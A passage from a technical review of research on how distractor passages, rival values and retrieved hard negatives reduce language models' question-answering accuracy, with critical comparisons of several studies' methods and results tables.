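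The paper does report where the wrong answers came from in a smaller experiment, in which GPT-4o had to find one fact in a passage from a novel. Several decoy sentences in the passage gave other values in the same phrasing. GPT-4o answered correctly in all ten trials with 100 sentences, and in eight of ten trials at each of the longer lengths (300, 500 and 1,000 sentences). All six wrong answers were decoy values. This is direct evidence that GPT-4o copied from decoys with the same sentence pattern, but the experiment didn't compare them with decoys phrased differently.

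Similar names may cause more trouble for some model designs than others. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) used a single sentence template in prompts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and varied only how many of a name's four words the distractors shared with the target, from none to three. It compared models that encode word order in every layer with models that encode it only in layers restricted to nearby text. The second design did worse at telling competing names apart, although it did better on question answering. In a separate task, it relied less on an item's position in a list and more on its content. The good results of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 on near-alias names may therefore not hold for every model.

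### A bound on accuracy as distractors multiply

Ghaffari and colleagues also derive a limit on accuracy from the attention-share formula. In their simplified model, the evidence has an attention score of at most γ, and each of N distractors has a score drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A temperature τ divides all the scores, so a lower temperature makes attention more selective. If the evidence's share of attention falls below a threshold ρ, accuracy is at most a base rate a₀, such as the accuracy of guessing.

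A single distractor can push the share below ρ on its own if its score exceeds

b = γ + τ × log((1 − ρ)/ρ)

The chance that one distractor stays below b is Φ(b/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all N do so is that number to the power N, which gives the bound:

accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) × Φ(b/σ)^N

Suppose a₀ is 0, ρ is 1/2, and τ and σ are both 1. The logarithm is then zero, so b equals γ. If γ is 3, each distractor stays below it with probability 0.99865, but the limit on accuracy falls as distractors are added, from 87% with 100 to 67% with 300 and 26% with 1,000. If γ is 4, the limit with 1,000 distractors is 97%. In general, the evidence's score must grow roughly as σ√(2 log N) to keep the limit high, from about 3.0 with 100 distractors to 3.7 with 1,000.

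The model's assumptions hold only loosely. Ghaffari and colleagues measured attention in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B and found that distractor scores didn't follow a normal distribution. The highest score was still within about 7% of √(2 log N) in five of six tests, and about 50% above it in the sixth. The GPT-4o results fit less well, because accuracy stayed at 80% from 300 to 1,000 sentences, whereas the bound would keep falling towards the base rate. The fitted curve accommodates this plateau with a base rate of 78%, far above what guessing would achieve.

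N counts only "effective" distractors, those that can score close to the evidence. Neither the bound nor the attention-share formula shows whether a high score comes from matching words or from similar meaning.

Ghaffari and colleagues tested the advice to reduce N. They gave GPT-4.1 100 HotpotQA questions in prompts of up to 512,000 tokens, then used BM25 to keep only the 16 passages that best matched each question's words. For the 79 questions whose gold passages all survived this filter at the longest length, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 70.9%. The filter had removed about 3,700 passages with less word overlap. So in very long prompts, a large amount of weakly matching text can cause errors that a few strongly matching passages do not.

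### Two values for the same key

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separates distractors that share only a sentence pattern from those that also share the thing asked about. Each prompt contains an evidence sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821," where the river is the key and 4821 is the value. The prompt ends with a question about the river's code and the unfinished answer "The secret code of the river is", so the model only has to supply the number.

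Liu filled the rest of the prompt with neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or with sentences in the same pattern. The same-pattern sentences had random values and keys drawn at random from 51 nouns, so some of them gave the river a second code by chance. Liu later regenerated each prompt and counted the extra codes for the river, so same-pattern prompts with and without one can be compared.

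The main measure is the loss, which is the drop in the log probability of the correct value compared with a prompt containing only the evidence and the question. A loss of 0.69 means the probability halved, and a loss of 2.3 means it fell to a tenth. The table covers prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. Its last two columns show how much of the variation in loss is explained by a statistical fit on attention share or on prompt length.

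| Model | Loss, no rival value | Loss, at least one rival | Explained by attention share | Explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 1.81 | 35% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.06 | 2.80 | 35% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.02 | 2.24 | 58% | 5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.02 | 1.38 | 41% | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34 | 3.24 | 45% | 8% |

Without a rival value, accuracy was between 97% and 100%, so distractors that shared only the sentence pattern had little effect. With at least one rival, accuracy was between 25% and 52%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, loss rose from 0.03 with no rival to 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two and 3.45 with six or more. In a further test, Liu inserted up to five same-pattern sentences that never mentioned the key, and their number explained less than 0.3% of the variation in loss.

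The low accuracy with rivals is hard to interpret as a failure. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7390, the question has no single correct answer. Liu's scoring treats 4821 as correct because the program chose it as the evidence, but nothing in the prompt marks it as the better answer. A model that answers "7390" repeats a sentence that answers the question as directly as the evidence does, so its answer isn't clearly a wrong-entity answer. The Jeff Dean error is different because the inserted sentence there was about another game. Liu also measured only the probability of the value designated as correct, and didn't count how often a model gave a rival value a higher probability.

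A model that picked one of the stated values at random would have accuracy within the observed range. Prompts contained an average of 0.8 rivals at 512 tokens and 3.2 at 2,048. If rivals occur at random, such a model would be right in about 43% of the shorter prompts that contain a rival and 27% of the longer ones.

An appendix experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues shows the same thing more clearly. They placed a sentence stating a secret code among 50 distractor sentences and asked Gemma-3-4B for the code. They replaced some of the neutral distractors with copies of the code sentence that gave other codes. Each figure in the first row below comes from 15 trials, and the second row gives the accuracy expected from choosing at random among the codes in the prompt.

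| Rival sentences | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Random choice | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

The model gave 26 correct answers in the 120 trials with a rival, and random choice would give about 22, so the steep fall in the curve is what one would expect from any reader with no reason to prefer one code over another. Ghaffari and colleagues instead interpret the fall as evidence that a few confusable distractors cause most of the errors, a pattern that other studies also report for hard negatives. Some answers also listed several codes, which is arguably the right response to such a prompt.

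A rival value can still cause a real error when something other than the prompt's wording determines which value is right. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a precomputed memory of a text containing an outdated fact, along with a correction. The model used the correction on more than nine-tenths of the items when the correction named the question it applied to, but on a tenth when it gave a labelled value without naming a question. When corrections named the question, the model adopted false values almost as readily as true ones.

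Shepard's control with false values records whether the model adopts the planted value, which most distractor studies don't. The model adopts a rival value far more often when the surrounding text explicitly links it to the question. Naming the question increases word overlap but also identifies what the value refers to, so copying and semantic confusion would both produce this result. Testing corrections that identify the question in completely different words would help distinguish the two explanations.

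### Attention share and the loss

Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received. For each model, Liu selected the eight attention heads that focused most on the evidence in the short prompt, then averaged the share of their attention that went to the evidence in every other prompt. The average was between 0.51 and 0.77 in short prompts and between 0.17 and 0.31 in prompts full of same-pattern sentences. Across 126,473 trials, this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%.

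Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, and after that the loss rose steeply. Adding the number of rival values to a fit that already included this share explained at most four more percentage points of the variation. Competition from rivals thus seems to show up almost entirely in the attention that the evidence loses.

This is weak evidence about same-pattern distractors on their own. In prompts without a rival value, attention share explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, because there was little loss to explain. Most of the relation comes from prompts with two or more equally good answers, where a head that attends to the river's code would have to split its attention between them. Liu did not test whether altering the attention changed the answers, so the share may reflect the model's uncertainty without causing it.

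### Why same-pattern distractors hurt in one study and not the other

Ghaffari and colleagues found that same-pattern records lowered accuracy to 85–97%, while Liu found that same-pattern sentences left it at 97–100%. The disagreement is smaller than the two papers' conclusions suggest. GPT-4.1, at 96.7%, is just below Liu's range, and the result for Gemma 3 12B is based on two or three errors. Claude Sonnet 4 is the main discrepancy. If its true error rate were 3%, four or more errors in 36 answers would occur about 2% of the time, which is unlikely but not negligible in a study with several such comparisons.

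If the difference is real, prompt length could contribute to it. Ghaffari and colleagues used prompts of about 21,000 tokens. Liu's figures for prompts without a rival come from prompts of 2,048 tokens or fewer, because every longer same-pattern prompt, from 4,096 tokens up, contained at least one rival. Length alone did little harm in either study. All three of Ghaffari and colleagues' models scored 100% with unrelated filler at the full length, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 96% to 100% with neutral text at up to 32,000 tokens. Length could still make same-pattern distractors more harmful, as it did for the repeated keyword in *NoLiMa*, but neither study tested that combination.

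Liu's prompts contained about 160 same-pattern sentences at 2,048 tokens, compared with 299 records in the other study. This estimate assumes that one such sentence in 51 would name the river on average, so the 3.2 rivals at that length imply about 160 sentences. The few prompts of this length that contained no rival raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss by only 0.03. If accuracy followed Ghaffari and colleagues' bound exactly, 97% with 160 distractors would become about 94% with 299, which would account for part of the gap. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) also found that accuracy fell as distractor density rose, in tests of Qwen2.5-7B-1M that kept the length and task constant.

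Liu's models made fewer errors even though they are smaller, and smaller models should be easier to mislead. They have 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, compared with 12 billion for Gemma 3 12B and probably far more for the two commercial models. Size can't explain the result unless Liu's task was also easier.

Liu's task was probably easier because the prompt restates the evidence sentence. The words "The secret code of the river is" match the evidence for seven words in a row, up to the number. A same-pattern sentence about a lamp matches for only five words, then differs at the key. An induction head could find the full match and raise the probability of the number after it, so copying by pattern matching would give the correct answer. Liu's high accuracy without rivals is therefore no evidence against copying. Ghaffari and colleagues' question, "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?", doesn't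 reproduce the start of the record, and the model must also write a structured reply with an identifier before or after its answer.

One result suggests that high accuracy doesn't require restating the sentence. In their appendix, Ghaffari and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B an ordinary question about a secret code, among distractors that gave codes in the same format under another label, such as "backup code". Accuracy was 100% with 20, 50 and 100 distractors. This agrees with Liu, although the changed label may have made these distractors easier to reject than ones about a different character's castle. Running Liu's experiment at 20,000 tokens with and without the restated sentence, and with the key excluded from the distractors, would separate the effects of length and wording.

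## Related-topic passages compared with passages that answer the question wrongly

The template experiments used distractors of a sentence or two. Amiraz and colleagues used whole passages, and compared those that merely share the question's topic with those that offer a wrong answer to it. Their score for a passage's distracting effect is the probability that a model shown only that passage fails to abstain:

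DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

Here q is the question, p is the irrelevant passage, and NO-RESPONSE is the reply that signals abstention. A score near 0 means the model almost certainly abstains, and a score near 1 means it almost certainly answers.

A model may also fail to abstain because it remembers the answer and ignores the instruction. Amiraz and colleagues argue that remembering the answer would affect all passages for a question about equally, so they use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question. They tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 4,700 questions from four datasets, including Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. One model, Falcon-3-3B, often answered regardless of what the passage contained, so most of its scores are near 1.

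### Four types of generated passage

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one passage of each of four types for every question. Its instructions included sample passages for "In which city would you find the Petronas twin towers?" and "How long is the Amazon river?", which show how the types differ for the same question. The last two columns below give the samples' word overlap with the question, counting exact matches and excluding stop words.

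| Type | Sample passage about the towers | Overlap, towers | Overlap, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Visitors can buy tickets from an agency with offices in Rome | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| Hypothetical | Planners considered Petaling Jaya as a site but didn't select it | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| Negation | Petaling Jaya is not home to the towers | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Modal statement | A singer, "not entirely sure", places the towers in Petaling Jaya | 3/5 | 2/3 |

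Of the four passage types, related-topic passages distracted models least. Modal statements, which present a wrong answer as uncertain, distracted them most on average. The pattern was similar across the question sets and models.

This ranking doesn't isolate word overlap, because the types also differ in whether they suggest a rival answer. The related-topic sample mentions Rome only as the location of a travel agency, while the other three connect Petaling Jaya with the question. In the Amazon samples, all four types have the same overlap. The related-topic sample gives the length of the Nile, and the modal one gives an old estimate for the Amazon. If the passages written for the 4,700 questions resemble these, the rival answer probably matters more than overlap. However, the paper doesn't measure overlap in any of those passages, and it gives no distraction scores for the samples.

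The types also overlap. The passage that led Falcon-3-3B to answer "Smokey and the Bandit II" came from the modal generator, but it describes the claim as a misconception, which fits the negation type better. The difference between those two types is therefore hard to interpret.

### Passages found by a retriever

Amiraz and colleagues compared the generated passages with ones retrieved from Wikipedia. Their standard retriever ranked passages by embedding similarity. In some tests they added a reranker, a model that processes the question and a passage together and rescores the top 20 results. To find passages related to the question but not to its answer, they also built an "answer-skewed" retriever, which subtracts the correct answer's vector from the question's vector and searches with the result.

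The irrelevant passages that ranked highest were also the most distracting on average, and reranking made the top five more distracting. When a better search system makes a mistake, the distractors it puts in the prompt are therefore more harmful. The standard retriever with reranking had the most distracting top irrelevant passage more often than any other method, although another method's was more distracting on about 48% of questions.

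The answer-skewed retriever found passages that were less distracting than those found by the standard one. Doubling the weight of the subtracted vector lowered the average distracting effect to 0.08, because many passages were then off topic. The effect was weaker at the normal weight too, possibly because subtracting the answer's vector also removes passages about similar answers, which are the most likely to contain a rival answer. The comparison doesn't include a retriever that ranks by words alone, such as BM25, so it can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of meaning.

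Some retrieved passages score highly because they seem to answer the question. For "When did One Piece first air on Cartoon Network?", one passage gives September 29, 2007, as the date of the dubbed episodes on that channel but doesn't mention the earlier broadcast in April 2005. All seven models gave it the maximum score of 1, but a careful person who saw only this passage might also answer "2007".

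### Word overlap in the published examples

The paper prints four questions, each with a gold passage, a "hard" distractor that misled a model and a "weak" one that didn't. Counting exact matches in the passages and their titles, again without stop words, gives these overlaps:

| Question | Gold | Hard distractor | Weak distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What movie has the song on the road again? | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
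| When did One Piece first air on Cartoon Network? | 5/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 |
| When was the first airbag put in a car? | 2/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Who started roses are red violets are blue? | 2/5 | 0/5 | 2/5 |

The hard distractor has the higher overlap in three of the four cases. In one of those three, the One Piece case, both distractors would score 5/6 if "networks" and "airing" counted as matches.

The last question is a clear counterexample. The weak distractor is about the song "Roses Are Red (My Love)" and repeats three consecutive words of the question. The hard distractor contains none of the question's content words. It refers to a "famous poem" and a "popular rhyme", and names Pierre de Ronsard as the source of the earliest verses comparing flowers. Llama-3.1-8B credited Ronsard, although the gold passage named Edmund Spenser. Semantic confusion, unlike copying based on exact words, can explain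 this error.

Each of the four hard distractors contains something that could answer the question. The weak distractors also mention films, dates and songwriters, but connect them with something other than what the question asks about. The presence of a possible answer therefore distinguishes hard distractors from weak ones in all four cases, while word overlap does so in three at most. Amiraz and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often either pattern holds.

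### Adding a distractor to the gold passage

The distracting effect is measured for a passage on its own. To test whether it predicts errors when the right answer is also available, Amiraz and colleagues placed one distractor before or after the gold passage on Natural Questions and averaged the results for the two orders. They called a distractor hard if its distracting effect was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer with the gold passage alone, and the percentage points lost after adding each kind of distractor.

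| Model | Accuracy, gold only | Loss, hard distractor | Loss, weak distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 5.9 | 1.0 |

Every model lost at least twice as many accuracy points with a hard distractor as with a weak one, but these figures don't measure wrong-entity answers. In all four printed examples, the wrong answer came from the distractor, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened overall.

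The ranking of passages by how distracting they were was largely the same across models, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect depends mostly on the passage and little on the model. The size of the effect varied more, so a passage that misleads one model can have little effect on another. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* scored 1.00 for Qwen-2.5-3B and only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. The Ronsard passage scored 1.00 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.05 for the same Llama model.

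Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each, taken from the retriever, from the reranker, or from whichever methods had produced the most distracting ones. Training on the most distracting passages gave the best overall accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 7.6 points over the other training sets.

Most of the gain came on prompts without a gold passage, where the model had to ignore the passages and recall the answer. When the prompt included a gold passage, the smaller model was slightly less accurate on Natural Questions after this training than after training on ordinary retrieved passages (55.6% against 57.1%). But it was more accurate when the other passages in the prompt were highly distracting (54.0% against 47.8%). The training therefore seems to have made the model better at choosing a gold passage over highly distracting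 ones.

### Wrong answers and changed subjects

*A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports a larger difference. It added five distractors to the evidence for each of 500 trivia questions. Mistral-7B answered 71.4% of the questions correctly when the distractors came from other questions, but 41.6% when a model had written them to support a plausible wrong answer. Filtering the passages by relevance raised these figures to 78.2% and 47.8%, so the gap stayed at about 30 points. The two kinds of distractor also differ in topic, and measuring how much of the gap this explains would require a third group of related passages that contain no rival answer.

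*Sieve and Sage* comes closer to that comparison. It takes a set of documents that supports the right answer and alters one document in one of three ways. A "conflicting" document gives a wrong answer to the question, such as Taipei 101 for the tallest building in the world. An "adversarial" document makes a similar statement about a different subject. A "negated" document mentions the right answer but denies it, for example by stating that the Burj Khalifa is *not* the tallest building.

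Converting the reported percentages to counts and pooling the five question sets gives the following results for 703 questions:

| Altered document | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Adversarial (different subject) | 25.5% |
| Conflicting (wrong answer) | 22.0% |
| Negated (right answer denied) | 50.4% |

Statements that answered the question wrongly lowered the score by 6.8 points, twice as much as statements about a different subject. They probably also shared more words with the question. One sample question asks where the Iowa State football coach came from. The sentence with the answer shares four of the question's five content words, while the adversarial version, about a player from Minnesota State, shares only "state". A conflicting version that changed only the coach's home town would keep all four.

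The paper's remark about lexical overlap concerns the negated documents, which *raised* accuracy. The paper suggests that models rely on shared words and on memory, and so give the right name even though the document denies it. None of its experiments test this by varying the overlap. Such reliance would produce this result, but a model could also be correct simply by giving the only name available, because the negated document repeats the right answer and need not offer an alternative. The result also can't show how wrong-entity answers arise, since the name given is the right one.

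### Similar distractors in reasoning problems

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) varies how similar the distractors are to the target problem while holding their number fixed. Its benchmark, CogLoadBench, puts the target problem among others of the same general kind and asks the model to solve only that one. Low-similarity distractors differ from the target in both setting and structure. High-similarity distractors share its setting but need different reasoning. The table gives average accuracy for five open models on 200 problems of each kind.

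| Task | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 87.8% | 79.7% |
| Following a chain of changes | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| Completing an analogy | 52.3% | 21.0% |

Similar distractors did harm in two tasks and helped slightly in the third, the chain task, where the model has to trace an invented substance such as Sexefe back to what it was made from. Gupta, Liu and Zou explain that the names in the question identify the right chain, so the model doesn't confuse it with a similar chain that uses other names. This agrees with Ghaffari and colleagues' finding that their same-domain records did no measurable harm.

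The arithmetic result does not separate the effect of topic from the effect of wording. In the published example, the question is how many scones Julia has now. The similar distractor is about Julia's cookies, and the dissimilar one is about Gavin's catches in a ball game. The similar distractor therefore shares both a name and a setting with the question, and either could have caused the extra errors.

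The large drop in the analogy task may come from ambiguous questions rather than a failure of the models. Each problem shows pairs of words with codes that follow a hidden rule, such as adding an exclamation mark before the code, and the model must apply the rule to a new pair. Similar distractors use the same type of word pair with a different rule. The published prompt seems to give no other sign of which examples belong with the new pair, so the question may have no single right answer. Four distractor problems supply twelve example pairs, while the intended rule has only three.

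The analogy prompt allows three rules, so random choice would be right about a third of the time, but all five models scored between 12% and 27%. They probably applied a distractor's rule more often than chance would predict, although badly formatted answers could also lower the scores. The accuracy tables don't give the share of answers taken from a distractor, and the paper raises the possibility of such answers only as a hypothesis about human readers.

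Gupta, Liu and Zou also tested questions about scientific papers and legal contracts, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models. Distractors close in meaning lowered average scores there too, and the size of the drop varied by question set. The researchers didn't control wording in these tests either.

### The same claim in different words

An experiment has to express the same wrong answer in several ways to separate wording from meaning. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*. They recorded each model's answer from memory, changed it, and wrote false evidence for the changed answer. If a model answered that season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* had 23 episodes, the evidence might be that the season "consists of a total of 15 episodes". The model then chose between its original answer, the false one and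 "Uncertain".

Direct evidence states the false answer in one sentence. The researchers repeated this sentence, added paraphrases of it, or replaced it with indirect evidence, which adds details such as the title of the first episode. The table shows how often each model chose the false answer on Natural Questions. The last column covers slightly fewer questions than the others.

| Model | One direct sentence | Same sentence three times | Direct sentence and two paraphrases | Three indirect sentences |
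|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.8% | 93.2% | 96.7% | 94.1% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 96.9% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 59.9% | 76.1% | 83.3% | 80.9% |
| ChatGPT | 75.2% | 72.8% | 86.8% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4 | 48.0% | 80.9% | 87.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.4% | 88.2% | 93.1% | 71.3% |

All six models chose the false answer more often after paraphrases than after exact repetition, by about 6 points on average. We wouldn't expect this if a model needed one particular wording to adopt an answer. The models could still be copying, because several paraphrases can share more words with the question than one repeated phrasing does, and each paraphrase contains the false answer.

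GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 followed indirect evidence far less often than the repeated sentence, while ChatGPT and LLaMA3.2-3B followed indirect evidence more often. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the indirect version also adds information.

Li and colleagues' design also differs from retrieval with a distractor. The prompt contains no gold passage, so the false evidence competes only with the model's memory, and the multiple-choice format should weaken plain copying. The high rates show that models readily accept a false claim under these conditions, but they don't show how models choose between two passages.

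Paraphrasing may also change how useful a passage is. In *Knowledge Corpus Error in Question Answering* (2023), gold passages paraphrased by a language model led to better answers than the originals in most tests on three of four question sets. Paraphrasing could also make a distractor more persuasive. If the number of errors did not change after a paraphrase, the loss of shared words might have reduced errors while the clearer text increased them. A fair test would therefore also need a paraphrase that keeps the question's words.

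Rizwan and colleagues designed distractors for summarization by asking a model to reuse a news article's distinctive words and names in a text from which a reader couldn't tell what the article was about. The same method could produce distractors for question answering like the sentence about Tom Birch's board game.

### Distractors in another language

Translating a distractor keeps its meaning but removes most of the words it shares with the question, except names and numbers that look the same in both languages. If models copy by matching words, a translated distractor should do much less harm than one in the question's language.

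In *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025) tested four models on three question sets covering 48 languages. Distractors in any language lowered answer quality, and those in the question's language lowered it only slightly more. This is evidence against exact word matching as the main cause of the drop.

The evidence is limited because the researchers searched Wikipedia separately in each language, so the distractors differed in content as well as language. On two of the three question sets, their scoring also required the answer to be in the question's language, so a foreign-language passage could cause an error just by leading the model to reply in the wrong language. They measured accuracy and each passage's influence on the answer, but did not count entities taken from distractors.

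In a related test, Qi and colleagues gave models translations of the same gold passage in twelve languages and checked whether accuracy was higher when the passage's language shared more word pieces with the question's language. The correlations were low and not statistically significant. Models answered best when the passage and question were in the same language, but the researchers think the main difficulty was writing the answer in the right language, which could hide an effect of shared vocabulary.

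The slightly stronger effect of distractors in the question's language could also come from a preference for that language. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) identifies the question's language and the dominance of a source's language as the two main influences on how models resolve conflicts between sources. A more exact test would present the same rival answer in the question's language and in translation, and count how often the model gives it in each case. The benchmark in *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), where Chinese and English passages support different answers to the same question, is a possible starting point.

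## Distractors chosen by retrieval rank

Most of the distractors discussed so far are ones that researchers wrote for their experiments. In a working system, distractors come from a retriever, so several studies use top-ranked search results and treat a high rank as a sign that a passage is likely to distract the model. These tests are closer to real use, but rank reflects several properties of a passage at once.

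*Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes BM25's hard negatives as biased towards exact term matching, while *Boosted Dense Retriever* (2021) presents it as an advantage that such passages are at least on topic. Dense (embedding-based) retrievers are meant to rank by meaning, but Rizwan et al. and Fayyaz et al. found that wording also affects their scores.

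High-ranked passages are also more likely to answer the question. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, warns that many supposed hard negatives are unlabelled correct passages. Researchers usually discard passages that contain the answer string, but this filter misses answers that are worded differently. The passages it misses help the model, so distractors look less harmful than they are.

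### Random passages as the first comparison

Early studies compared retrieved distractors with random passages. In *Rethinking Relevance*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B, a small open model, the gold passage for a question along with high-ranked passages that lacked the answer. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, for example, a distractor might give the colour of his wife's horse. Accuracy fell from 56.4% with the gold passage alone to 42.8% with one distractor and 37.8% with 18. Random Wikipedia passages sometimes raised accuracy, by 6.6 points when 15 were added to four retrieved passages.

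This second result became known as the "power of noise", after the title of the full paper. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced it and traced most of it to the test's settings. The prompt asked for at most five tokens, and the program cut off every output after 15. Llama 3 8B scored only 14.6% with the gold passage alone, because most of its outputs contained a blank to fill in instead of an answer. Adding random passages made these malformed outputs less common. With a clearer prompt and a 100-token limit, Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages added. Adding random passages lowered the other four models' scores by between 0.2 and 2.6 points.

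Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the retrieved-distractor test only under the old settings. Llama 2 scored 37.1% with ten retrieved distractors placed before the gold passage and 55.9% with ten random passages there instead. Some of this gap may also come from cut-off or malformed answers, which lower accuracy just as wrong-entity answers do. Even without these problems, the comparison could not separate the effect of wording from that of topic, because random passages share neither with the question.

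### Weaker competitors at the same length

Adding distractors also lengthens the prompt, which could lower accuracy by itself. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) kept the length fixed. They tested two small open models on SQuAD questions, using prompts of twenty 50-word snippets. One snippet came from the gold passage. In the hard version, the other 19 were the snippets BM25 ranked highest among those that did not contain the answer string. The control version kept four of these and replaced the other 15 with low-ranked SQuAD snippets that also lacked the answer string.

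| Model and measure | Gold snippet only | 19 hard | 4 hard, 15 low-ranked | Recovery (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, exact match | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 | 6.0 (1.0 to 11.0) |
| Phi-2, F1 | 70.4 | 45.9 | 51.6 | 5.7 (1.6 to 9.9) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 | 4.5 (−0.5 to 9.5) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, F1 | 68.3 | 38.7 | 45.5 | 6.8 (1.5 to 12.2) |

High-ranked snippets therefore do more harm than low-ranked ones at the same length, although the interval for Qwen's exact match includes zero. The replacement recovered 15% to 23% of what the models had lost. The rest of the loss could come from the longer prompt or the four remaining hard snippets.

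Repantis and colleagues call the effect semantic competition, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is semantic. BM25 chose the hard snippets by matching words, and these snippets would do more harm than low-ranked ones whether the model copied by pattern or confused meanings.

The scores are also weak evidence about wrong-entity answers. With 19 hard snippets, Phi-2's output contained the right answer for 70.0% of the questions but matched it exactly for only 24.5%, so many of the exact-match failures were right answers with other words around them. The share of outputs containing the right answer rose by 7 points for Phi-2 and 9 for Qwen when low-ranked snippets replaced the hard ones. The study doesn't report how many of the outputs without the right answer named something from a distractor.

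With 80-word snippets, the recovery for Qwen fell to 0.0 points for exact match and 2.0 for F1. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer snippets keep more of the context that shows which passage answers the question. There was also little exact-match accuracy to recover at this length, since 19 hard snippets had lowered it only from 31.0% to 29.5%. The gold-only score was lower than with 50-word snippets because the shorter snippets were centred on the answer, which made it easier to find.

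### Why the first distractors cost the most

The four hard snippets left in the control may have caused a disproportionate share of the harm. Gao and colleagues measured how harm grows with the proportion of hard distractors, in prompts of fixed length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained a gold passage and BM25 hard negatives mixed with either random Wikipedia passages or repeated filler text. GPT-4o-mini removed hard negatives that gave the answer in any wording, a stricter filter than string matching, and judged whether the models' answers were correct.

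They summarize the result as a drop ratio:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with 200 questions per setting, and the drop ratios calculated from it. The percentages are the proportion of distractors that are hard negatives. If each hard negative did equal harm, the drop ratio would be 0.1.

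| Model | Filler only | Random passages only | 10% hard, 90% filler | Hard only | Drop ratio, filler mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5% | 30.5% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 44.5% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5% | 91.5% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 0.50 |

(The paper's text gives 0.58 as the ratio for Qwen2.5-7B, but its detailed results give that value for Llama-3.1-8B.)

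At least half of the harm thus came from the first tenth of the hard negatives. The passages have 100 to 150 tokens each, so the prompt holds roughly a thousand passages, and a tenth is still about a hundred. The first ten or so lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only 1.5 points and didn't lower Qwen2.5-7B's at all.

The table also shows that models differ in what distracts them. Random passages did not lower the largest model's score, while hard negatives lowered it by 14 points. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B lost more points when random passages replaced filler than when hard negatives then replaced the random passages. Much of their loss at this length therefore had nothing to do with how well a passage matched the question.

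Gao and colleagues explain the uneven harm with the attention-share formula. Let p be the proportion of hard negatives, T the number of distractor tokens and g the number of tokens in the gold passage. If filler scores Δf below the gold passage and hard negatives score Δh below it, then, leaving out the question and instructions, the gold passage's share of attention is

share = g / (g + T × [(1 − p) × exp(−Δf) + p × exp(−Δh)])

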